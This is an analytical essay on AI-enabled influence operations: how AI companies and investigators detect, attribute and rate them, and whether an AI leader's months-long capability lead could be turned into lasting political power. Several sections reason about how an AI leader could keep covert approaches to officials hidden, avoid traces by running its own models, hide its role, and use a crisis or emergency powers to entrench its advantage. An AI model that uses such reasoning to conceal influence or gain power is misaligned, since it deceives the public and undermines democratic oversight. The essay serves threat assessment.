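Social media platforms see an influence operation's posts and accounts. AI companies may see the operation earlier, when its staff ask a chatbot to help them plan and write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company can catch operations while people are still building them but loses sight of them once they go live. Outsiders often supply the first lead. A tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenary group, led Anthropic to a Russian operator writing material for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

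Investigators usually look for supposedly independent accounts that behave too much alike. On 11 September 2025, several news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced about 70 such sites, which shared hosting, to one French advertising agency.

The table shows how long some operations ran before someone exposed them publicly. The companies may have noticed them earlier than they published.

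| Case | Earliest known activity | Public exposure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's "white genocide" messages | May 2025 | May 2025 | Hours |
| Chinese campaign against a Japanese politician | October 2025 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Iranian operation using fake journalists | July 2025 | October 2026 | 15 months |
| Fake Russian-run institute | February 2025 | August 2026 | 18 months |

Grok's off-topic messages were obvious at once, but the fake journalists and the institute lasted far longer because they looked like ordinary publishing. A leader with a nine-month capability lead might therefore finish a quiet operation before anyone exposed it, although quiet operations have so far reached few people.

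Garcia and Giordano (2026) argue in *Irregular Warfare, Part Two* that AI makes influence campaigns far harder to detect because it can produce subtle, personalised distortions instead of crude falsehoods, but they give no data. The companies' records so far are partial evidence against this claim, since an operator who uses someone else's AI gives investigators another place to look. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts uncovered the fake institute, although most of the institute's website did not come from ChatGPT.

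This source of evidence would largely disappear if the operator were an AI leader running its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The wider programme ran Chinese models on its own computers, so OpenAI might never have learned of the campaign if the user had not come back for editing. Social media platforms did better, removing almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, by the user's own count.

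### Proving who ran it

Attribution draws on different evidence, much of it left by careless operators. Iranian operators told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, and Anthropic matched this with public information to identify three state propaganda bodies. The fake institute called a German government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light where Germans would say "traffic-light coalition". A policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD (2026) linked a network of accounts to China partly because they were most active during Chinese office hours.

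Leaks are sometimes the best evidence of influence operations. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, that revealed extensive AI-enabled operations aimed at Western social media. Researchers at Vanderbilt University found and archived the documents, and *The New York Times* reported on them in August 2025.

Even good evidence often fails to identify who gave the orders. OpenAI thought a company running campaigns for hire was probably behind the Iranian journalists, but could not identify the company. Anthropic found the French agency but could not confirm its customers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) links one group of accounts to the interests of the Chinese Communist Party without establishing which institution the operators worked for. A leader that hired contractors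 could conceal its role in the same way.

A government can investigate further than a company because it can intercept communications and compel testimony, but it is slow and may not want to reveal how it knows. In February 2018, 15 months after the 2016 election, American prosecutors charged staff of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind many fake accounts during the campaign.

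Better AI would remove some of these clues, because it can write idiomatic German and post at any hour. But employees could still leak documents, and payments to contractors could still be traced.

### The Breakout Scale and the record since 2024

To compare operations, investigators often use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It rates how far an operation's material has spread:

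1. It stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence.

OpenAI's first detailed report, in May 2024, covered five influence operations. They included the Chinese network Spamouflage, the Russian effort Doppelganger and one run by the Israeli company STOIC, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024). None scored above 2, according to *OpenAI and Meta Push Back Against Covert Influence Ops*. Tadepalli relies on those scores when he calls such operations "hilariously" ineffective.

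Later ratings are more mixed. The table gives a selection from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of 2026.

| Operation | Rating | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts criticising American data centres and tariffs | 1 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| French agency's fake news sites | 2 | At least 8,913 articles, most with little visible engagement |
| Posts for the Russian network Rybar | High 3 | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post |
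| Russian articles under an invented academic's name | Low 4 | 53 articles found online, some on African news sites |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | 4 | Daily radio broadcasts |
| Iranian fake journalists | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Russian-run research centre in Latin America | 5 | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials |

AI played a small part in the operation that received the highest rating. Its Russian operators ran a front called the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was those employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they also took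 credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI thought the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI.

Rybar's posts are better evidence of what AI text contributes. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from an account with 827. Since the same AI wrote them all from one prompt, the difference in reach probably came from the accounts rather than the text. This fits the evidence from election campaigns that attention is harder to get than good arguments.

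The scale also has a serious limitation as a measure of political influence, because it measures how far material spreads rather than whether anyone believed it. A newspaper article can score 4 without persuading anyone. The scale also couldn't rate a private conversation that persuaded a minister to drop a treaty, because there would be no public material to assess.

### Operations that nobody caught

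All these reports have a selection bias because they include only operations that someone caught. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but nobody knows how many it missed. If careless operators are easier to catch, the reports make covert influence look weaker than it is. They could also make it look stronger, because material that spreads widely attracts journalists and fact-checkers. Investigators may also see only part of a known operation. OpenAI once rated an operation's public posts at the low end of Category 2 but had too little evidence to judge its covert activity, which included deceptive approaches to individuals.

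Researchers can learn more about a known operation by measuring its effect on people who could have seen it. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) did this for the 2016 American election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the campaign and used the accounts those people followed to work out which Russian posts could have reached them. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, about 4 Russian posts a day could have reached the average user, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

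Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study can't rule out a very small effect, and it covers neither Facebook nor the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. It shows why a large view count can mislead, since most of the views may come from a few people who already agree.

Future operations might differ from past ones. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that groups of AI personas could keep stable identities, remember earlier conversations, join communities and adjust to what works, with little human direction. The personas would not need especially good arguments, because they could fake widespread agreement, and people are influenced by what they think those around them believe. Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for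 unusual coordination and an independent network of observers to share evidence.

The closest cases so far have been unimpressive. A Turkish company's platform ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics and used electoral data to target all 222 constituencies. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation spread to real communities and rated it 2. But those accounts mostly inflated views and repeated prepared material, so their failure is weak evidence about personas that can hold a conversation for months.

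### How the risk of exposure accumulates

An actor that makes many hidden approaches is likely to have at least one exposed, even if each is fairly safe. Suppose a leader secretly approaches 50 officials, each approach has a 2 percent chance of exposure, and the risks are independent. The chance that all 50 stay hidden is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

If each of 50 approaches independently has a 2 percent risk of exposure, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one comes to light. With 100 approaches, the chance that all stay secret falls to 13 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping all 50 hidden, the leader would have to cut the risk of each from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent.

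The risks are rarely independent, because the approaches may share a contractor, a model or a target country's security service. In the table, the initial risk of each approach stays at 2 percent on average, and only the relationship between the risks changes.

| How the risks are related | Chance that all 50 stay hidden | Average number exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 1 |
| Even odds that the country is alert (4% risk each) or not (no risk) | 56% | 1 |
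| One shared weakness exposes all 50 or none | 98% | 1 |
| Independent, but any discovery leads investigators to the rest | 36% | 32 |

When operations share the same risks, they tend to be exposed together, which raises the chance that none is exposed at all. An operator that cares only about avoiding any exposure might therefore prefer to run everything through one reliable system, though the operator would lose everything if that system failed.

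The last row is the worst for the leader, and it resembles some real investigations. Investigators linked the French agency's 70 sites through their shared hosting. A social media account that attacked Takaichi had earlier insulted a Chinese dissident, which helped OpenAI connect the two campaigns. An AI leader might be especially vulnerable to this kind of discovery if it used one model everywhere, because officials who compared their conversations might recognise the same arguments.

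The approaches also have different risks. An official has colleagues, security training and sometimes a legal duty to report foreign contacts, so 2 percent could be far too low. But officials who have accepted favours have reasons to keep quiet.

### When exposure hurts the operator

Romania responded unusually fast to a suspected influence operation. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom pollsters had hardly noticed, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 percent of the vote. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents describing coordinated promotion of Georgescu on TikTok and undeclared payments to people who posted about him. Two days later the constitutional court annulled the election.

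The court acted before anyone had publicly proved who was responsible. The documents compared the campaign to Russian operations but did not show that Moscow had directed it. The Romanian news outlet Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, which was in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu.

The authorities barred Georgescu from the 2025 rerun, so whoever backed him lost their candidate. But his supporters mostly stayed with the nationalist cause. Georgescu and another nationalist, George Simion, had together won about 37 percent in November 2024. Simion alone won about 41 percent in the first round in May, before losing the runoff. Much of the anger was directed at the court for cancelling the November vote.

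*Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020), a survey experiment on Americans, helps explain such reactions. People were more likely to condemn foreign interference, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the interference helped the other party than when it helped their own. Most rejected a military response even when their own party was the target. If real voters behave similarly, the side that benefited may defend or excuse an exposed operation, which would weaken demands for punishment. Interference could also damage a country by dividing it over how to respond, but this would not give an AI leader the particular policy it wanted.

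Companies may face little punishment. Within about two days, xAI blamed Grok's outburst on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. It promised closer monitoring and began publishing those instructions, but did not name the person responsible. The episode embarrassed xAI, but the company kept Grok running.

Attempts to influence lawmakers can annoy the people they target. In January 2026, conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that could restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* suggests the campaign may have been paid for, because the posts resembled earlier ones that influencers had been paid to write. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Brian Mast, accused the influencers of copying Nvidia's talking points so closely that they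 all made the same spelling mistake. His accusation doesn't prove that Nvidia paid anyone.

Tadepalli also writes that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of sockpuppets (fake accounts posing as ordinary people) arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Nvidia would benefit from the message, which is a clue to who might have paid for it, but attribution requires evidence of payment or control.

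Exposure often does little more than interrupt an operation. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose material appeared on the sites of two Iranian operations it had exposed in 2024 (OpenAI, *Iranian influence nexus*, 2025). A leading power has more to lose from exposure than a contractor with disposable accounts, because it could lose treaties and customers unrelated to the operation.

### Does open persuasion work better?

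An actor that argues openly has no secret to protect, and the historical evidence slightly favours open influence over covert influence. Levin (2016), in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, studied 117 interventions by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia in other countries' elections between 1946 and 2000. On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points, and overt interventions worked better than covert ones.

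Levin's comparison doesn't show that words alone work better when used openly. Many overt interventions were promises or threats backed by money. Before Italy's 1948 election, for example, the United States threatened to end aid if the Communists won. Great powers also tend to intervene openly where voters like them and secretly where open support would hurt their candidate, so the elections in the covert cases may already have been harder to influence.

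Disclosing that AI wrote a message seems to do little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as geoengineering. They told some readers that an AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, although more than nine in ten readers believed the labels.

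Labeling text as AI-generated doesn't reveal who sent it or why, and experiments have had mixed results on whether naming a foreign sponsor makes its messages less persuasive. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* (2020), Nassetta and Gross found that labels naming the Russian state as the funder of RT, its international broadcaster, could reduce the effect of false claims about an election, but only when viewers noticed the labels. In *Questioning More* (2021), Carter and Carter found that RT's coverage made Americans more willing to give up their country's global leadership role even when they knew that Russia paid for it. The results may differ because knowing the source helps viewers doubt a factual claim, while an argument about what America should do can persuade them regardless of who makes it.

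Open channels can also get more attention. Among its cases, Anthropic found the widest real reach where state media distributed the material. Chatbots have also changed people's views far more in overt conversations than by stealth.

Some purposes still require concealment. The Lima email needed a false sender, because Peruvian schools would have ignored a Russian official asking them to commemorate Bandera. The Iranian articles needed authors who looked independent to get past editors. A leader with a good case for a trade agreement would probably lose little by having its AI argue for it openly, with the leader's name on every message. To make a rival government distrust a loyal ally on false evidence, the leader would have to hide its role, and it would succeed only if nobody traced the evidence before the government acted.

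## How fast political influence arrives compared with factories and weapons

Investigators sometimes take a year or more to expose an influence operation, so an AI leader may well finish one before it is exposed. But rivals' AI may catch up sooner than that, which would end the leader's advantage in persuasion. Persuasion is a fast route to power only if it wins the decision the leader wants before rivals catch up, and well before the leader's new factories and weapons would have brought the same influence.

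### Some decisions take longer than a data centre

Researchers have measured fairly well how long weapons, data centres and chip factories take to build. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers 104 of the Defense Department's most expensive weapons programmes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses satellite images and permits to date the construction of large American data centres. Semiconductor Digest reports an engineering company's estimate of the time from permits and design to a chip factory's first wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. Political decisions vary much more in how long they take, so the table gives one dated case or a fixed term for each.

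| | Case or measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Median chat in the contest between AI and expert persuaders | 14 minutes |
| News cycle | From Grok's "white genocide" messages to xAI's explanation | About 2 days |
| Crisis decision | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 13 days |
| Treaty ratification | North Atlantic Treaty, from signing to entry into force, 1949 | Under 5 months |
| Legislative session | One US Congress | 2 years |
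| Election cycle | US presidency | 4 years |
| Replacement of an elite | Average service of US Supreme Court justices who left between 1971 and 2006 | 26 years |
| Data centre | Epoch AI's range from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Chip factory | Semiconductor Digest's figures from permits to first wafers | About 20 months in Taiwan, 38 in the US |
| Major weapons programme | GAO's average for the largest US programmes | Over 12 years |

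Persuasion and negotiation are clearly faster than building factories or weapons when a government must decide within days or weeks. They can also be faster when the goal is a law, because a legislature may pass an urgent bill early in its session. But a leader in AI that had just missed the chance to influence a presidential election would wait almost four years for the next, long enough to build a chip factory in the United States or any of the data centres in Epoch AI's range. Treaties can also be slow. The Panama Canal treaties took 13 years to negotiate and, after they were signed, another two to enter into force.

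The weapons figure probably overstates how long an AI leader would have to wait, because it comes from the most expensive peacetime programmes and a leader might want cheap drones instead. Data centres, which matter most to an AI company, are also being built faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

### Britain's campaign to bring America into the war

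In September 1939, Gallup found that 90 percent of Americans opposed declaring war on Germany and sending forces, while 8 percent were in favour. Britain then ran a propaganda campaign in the United States that the historian Nicholas Cull considers one of the most extensive ever directed by one state at another. The United States entered the war 27 months after the poll. The table lists the main American steps towards war and the events that preceded them.

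| American step | What had just happened | What Britain offered besides arguments |
|---|---|---|
| November 1939: Congress allows arms sales to countries at war | Germany invaded Poland | Cash |
| September 1940: Roosevelt gives Britain 50 old destroyers | France fell and Germany began bombing Britain | 99-year leases on bases |
| March 1941: the Lend-Lease Act provides supplies without immediate payment | Britain was running out of dollars | A promise to settle later |
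| September 1941: Roosevelt orders the navy to shoot at German submarines on sight | A German submarine fired at the destroyer USS *Greer* | Nothing new |
| December 1941: the United States enters the war | Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war | Nothing new |

Before Pearl Harbor, Americans became much more willing to take risks for Britain, but most still didn't want to enter the war. The National WWII Museum's *The Great Debate* reports that by September 1940, 52 percent thought the country should risk war to help Britain. By April 1941, 68 percent favoured war if there was no other way to defeat the Axis powers. But in the same month, 81 percent said they would vote to stay out if asked to choose then, and *Historians and the isolationists*, an essay on these polls, finds that answers to this question changed only very slightly during 1941.

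Historians disagree about how much of this change to credit to British persuasion. Becky Little, writing for History.com, relays the strongest claim, which links a shift in American opinion to William Stephenson, the British intelligence chief who set up in New York in June 1940. But France was collapsing just as he arrived, so we can't tell from the polls how much of the shift came from his work and how much from the news. According to Teaching American History, Roosevelt was also making the case himself, asking for the nation's support as he announced each policy.

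According to HistoryNet, events mattered most, but propaganda shaped opinion at crucial moments. In its review of Cull's book, Kirkus Reviews suspected that British skill mattered less than the government's decision to stop obstructing American reporters and let them describe the bombing. Cull (1995) concludes that propaganda brought America to the brink of war, and that Japan and Hitler then brought it in.

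Britain also used money. Spartacus Educational's *British Security Coordination* quotes the secret history of Stephenson's organisation, which describes a plan to find existing pro-British groups and subsidise them where necessary. Osborne's *Highlights of British and German Propaganda in the United States, 1939-1941* describes Germany's own costly campaign there. But Germany couldn't stop American aid to Britain, even though most Americans already wanted to stay out of the war, as Germany hoped they would.

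The quickest success came from approaching one sympathetic decision-maker. On 8 December 1940 Churchill wrote to Roosevelt, setting out what Britain needed and warning that it would soon be unable to pay. Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act 93 days later. He had wanted to help Britain for some time and had just won re-election, so the letter didn't have to change his mind, and instead gave him information and a reason to act now. Publishers Weekly's review of Cull's *Selling War* describes a similar pattern in propaganda more widely, which worked best when it sped up changes already under way and was especially effective with an elite that already admired Britain.

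An AI leader might match those 93 days if it found a president who already agreed with it. It couldn't count on doing better than Britain did with a reluctant public. In an emergency, factories can even be faster than persuasion. Chrysler began building a tank factory near Detroit in September 1940 and finished its first tank the following April.

### The Italian election of 1948

The US campaign to influence Italy's 1948 election took only about four months, mainly because the election date was already set. In December 1947 the National Security Council authorised covert psychological operations abroad, and the CIA passed money to the Christian Democrats and other anti-communist parties before the vote on 18 April. Most of the campaign was public. American broadcasts praised Western aid, and Italian Americans wrote to relatives in Italy urging them to vote against the Communists. In March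 the United States, Britain and France proposed returning the disputed city of Trieste to Italy.

The Christian Democrats won 48.5 percent of the vote. The alliance of Communists and Socialists won 31 percent, down from almost 40 percent for the two parties combined in 1946. It is impossible to say how much of that decline came from American persuasion, because the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 had also frightened many Italians, and the Catholic Church had a network of local committees getting voters to the polls.

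As a rough guide, Levin's average effect for great-power interventions is about 3 percentage points. Without those 3 points, the Christian Democrats would still have finished far ahead. They won 305 of the 574 seats in the lower house, and losing 3 percent of all seats, or 17, would have left them with 288, the smallest possible majority. Levin's average includes much weaker interventions, so the effect in Italy may have been larger. American persuasion was only part of that effect, since much of the campaign consisted of aid and the threat to withdraw it.

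That threat was believable because Italy was already receiving American wheat and coal. An AI leader could write millions of letters to Italian voters in an afternoon, but to make the same threat it would need access to farms and mines that could supply Italy. Keeping Italy's government friendly also took more than one campaign, and the CIA kept funding Italian parties for years.

### Capability leads last months

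Open-weight models put a rough limit on how long an AI leader can be the only one with an ability it sells publicly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long before each major open-weight model's release a commercial model had first matched its score on a common index. Several flagship models were roughly two to six months behind. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, the same length of time as between Churchill's letter to Roosevelt and the signing of the Lend-Lease Act.

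Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both figures could overstate a leader's exclusive period, because another company's closed model may be much closer to the leader's than any open one is. They could also understate it because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that used its best model privately for three months before selling it would have about six months before anyone could download an equally capable model.

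Six months is a large gap at the current pace. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, rates software tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model six months ahead could therefore handle tasks about 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2 times as long. AI's persuasiveness has grown much more slowly, so the same lead would not make a model three times as persuasive.

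A lead could also grow. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. If a leader starts six months ahead and moves at double speed while its rival keeps to the old pace, then after six months its lead has grown to a year, because it has made a year's worth of progress and the rival half a year's. But AI is probably speeding up rivals' research as well, and if everyone accelerates equally, the leader gains no extra time.

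### A six-month lead, an election and a crisis

If a six-month lead is equally likely to begin at any point in a country's four-year election cycle, the chance that an election falls within it is 6/48, or one in eight. The chance is lower if the leader also needs its better AI to help pass a law afterwards. An American president takes office about two and a half months after the election, and even Lend-Lease took two months to get through Congress. The election would therefore have to come in the first month and a half of the lead, which has a chance of 1.5/48, or about 3 percent.

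A leader willing to accept influence in any country would have better odds. Among 20 countries with unrelated four-year election cycles, the chance that at least one holds an election during the lead is 1 − (7/8)^20, or 93 percent, though it might not be a country that matters to the leader.

A two-week crisis fits within a six-month lead, but the leader can't schedule one. Suppose that useful crises begin at random, once every two years on average. A crisis has to begin in the first 24 weeks to leave two weeks for a decision before the lead ends. The chance of at least one such crisis is 1 − e^(−24/104), or 21 percent.

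If officials need three months of working with an AI before they trust it in an emergency, only 11 of those weeks remain and the chance falls to 10 percent. A supplier whose AI the ministry already consults avoids this wait. When a lead is short, having an AI adviser already in place could therefore help more than making it more eloquent.

### Why a lead in persuasion may be shorter

A leader that is six months ahead in general ability may not be six months ahead in persuasion, because lags differ between skills. For instance, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking than Epoch AI's four-month average for general capability.

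The lag is probably shorter in persuasion. Companies' best models differ little in how far they move opinion, so a rival with a slightly worse model is almost as persuasive. Special training can also let small models catch up, and outsiders mainly need enough recorded conversations for that training.

Persuasion is also hard to keep secret from rivals. A company can hide a new chip design for years, but its AI has to show an argument to every person it wants to convince. Rivals can collect these arguments and copy the good ones. They can also rebut them, as the correcting AI did in the conspiracy experiments, which is easier than matching the leader's AI.

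These reasons apply best to single conversations. To win over a divided cabinet, the leader's AI may have to plan for weeks, predict how ministers will react to each other and change its plan when one resigns. That depends more on general ability, so the lead might last just as long. A rival that downloads an equally good model also doesn't get the leader's users or the private record of what has persuaded them.

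### Decisions that outlast the lead

A short lead may be enough if the leader uses it to win a decision that others can't easily undo. Treaties, mergers and grants of authority are the most obvious candidates.

A treaty's withdrawal clause largely determines how long it binds a country. The North Atlantic Treaty allowed no member to leave for its first 20 years. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences let either side leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. An AI leader that got a treaty with such a short notice period might lose it at the next change of government.

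Mergers can be harder to reverse because the two companies combine their staff, products and data. American regulators let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012. Eight years later they sued to undo the purchase, and a federal judge ruled against them in 2025.

A legislature can grant authority faster than a country can build factories or weapons. On 4 August 1964 the US Navy reported a second North Vietnamese attack on its ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, which almost certainly never happened. Three days later Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against. Congress didn't repeal the resolution until January 1971, and by then the country had fought a long war. If the leading AI supplied the mistaken analysis in such a crisis, the effect could last for years, even if its owner lost the lead the following month.

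The main objection is that people usually take more care over decisions they can't undo. The US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, and large mergers face months of review. These delays use up a short lead and give opponents time to organise. Emergency powers are the worrying exception, because a crisis gives legislators a reason to skip the usual checks. These powers would be safer if they expired after a few months, since legislators would then have to vote on renewing them once the crisis had passed and rivals' AI had improved.

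The authority also has to go to someone who will use it as the leader wants. Congress gave its Tonkin authority to the president, who was free to ignore whoever had argued for it. A leader would gain more from a decision that extended its own lead. In Kastner's story, for example, the president gives rival projects' computers to the leading company. That would turn a few months of political influence into a lasting advantage in computing power.

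### Influence that speeds up the buildout

Political influence can work without new factories when the other side gives up little by agreeing, such as in the choice of a technical standard. It is much weaker when a government has to give up something it values, because the deals it will accept then depend on the money, goods or forces behind the leader's promises and threats. A leader might therefore do better to use its influence at home to get its factories built sooner.

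Chip factories seem to offer the most room for this. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the slower American pace to permits and to builders not working around the clock. Research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020, reported by TrendForce, found an average of 736 days from groundbreaking to production in the United States and 654 in Taiwan, a difference of less than three months. The difference is about 18 months in the estimates that include permits and design. The two sets of figures cover different factories, but they suggest that much of the American delay comes before groundbreaking, which supports the point about permits.

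If a leader could persuade officials to halve an 18-month delay, its factory would open nine months earlier, more than the lead in the example. But it would have to persuade many of them. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* calls for regulatory support at the local, state and federal levels, and even a president who wants a factory can't issue every permit it needs. An AI that filled in applications quickly and accurately might save more time than one that argued with officials.

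Government support can't remove every delay. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has finished building its second Arizona factory but doesn't expect volume production until 2027, according to the City of Phoenix. Waiting for support can also cause delays. Samsung's Texas plant fell behind schedule because subsidies hadn't arrived, according to TrendForce.

Weapons programmes show more clearly that persuading a minister to approve a faster schedule doesn't make untested technology work. The Defense Department already has a fast track that should take five years, but GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies. Some are now reaching the end of the fast track without a weapon that troops can use. AI might help more by solving the engineering problems, but that is a different use of an AI lead from persuasion.

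Factories can in turn bring political influence. A new plant provides jobs, which gives the local legislator a reason to protect the company that owns it. This could start a cycle in which influence speeds up construction and the new factories bring more influence. But each round takes at least as long as building a factory, so the cycle can't produce much within a six-month lead.

An alliance can avoid part of this delay, because the ally may already have the factories. Britain could not have built an industry the size of America's during the war, but Lend-Lease gave it a share of American production. Still, most of the supplies came after 1941, because the United States first had to expand its own factories.
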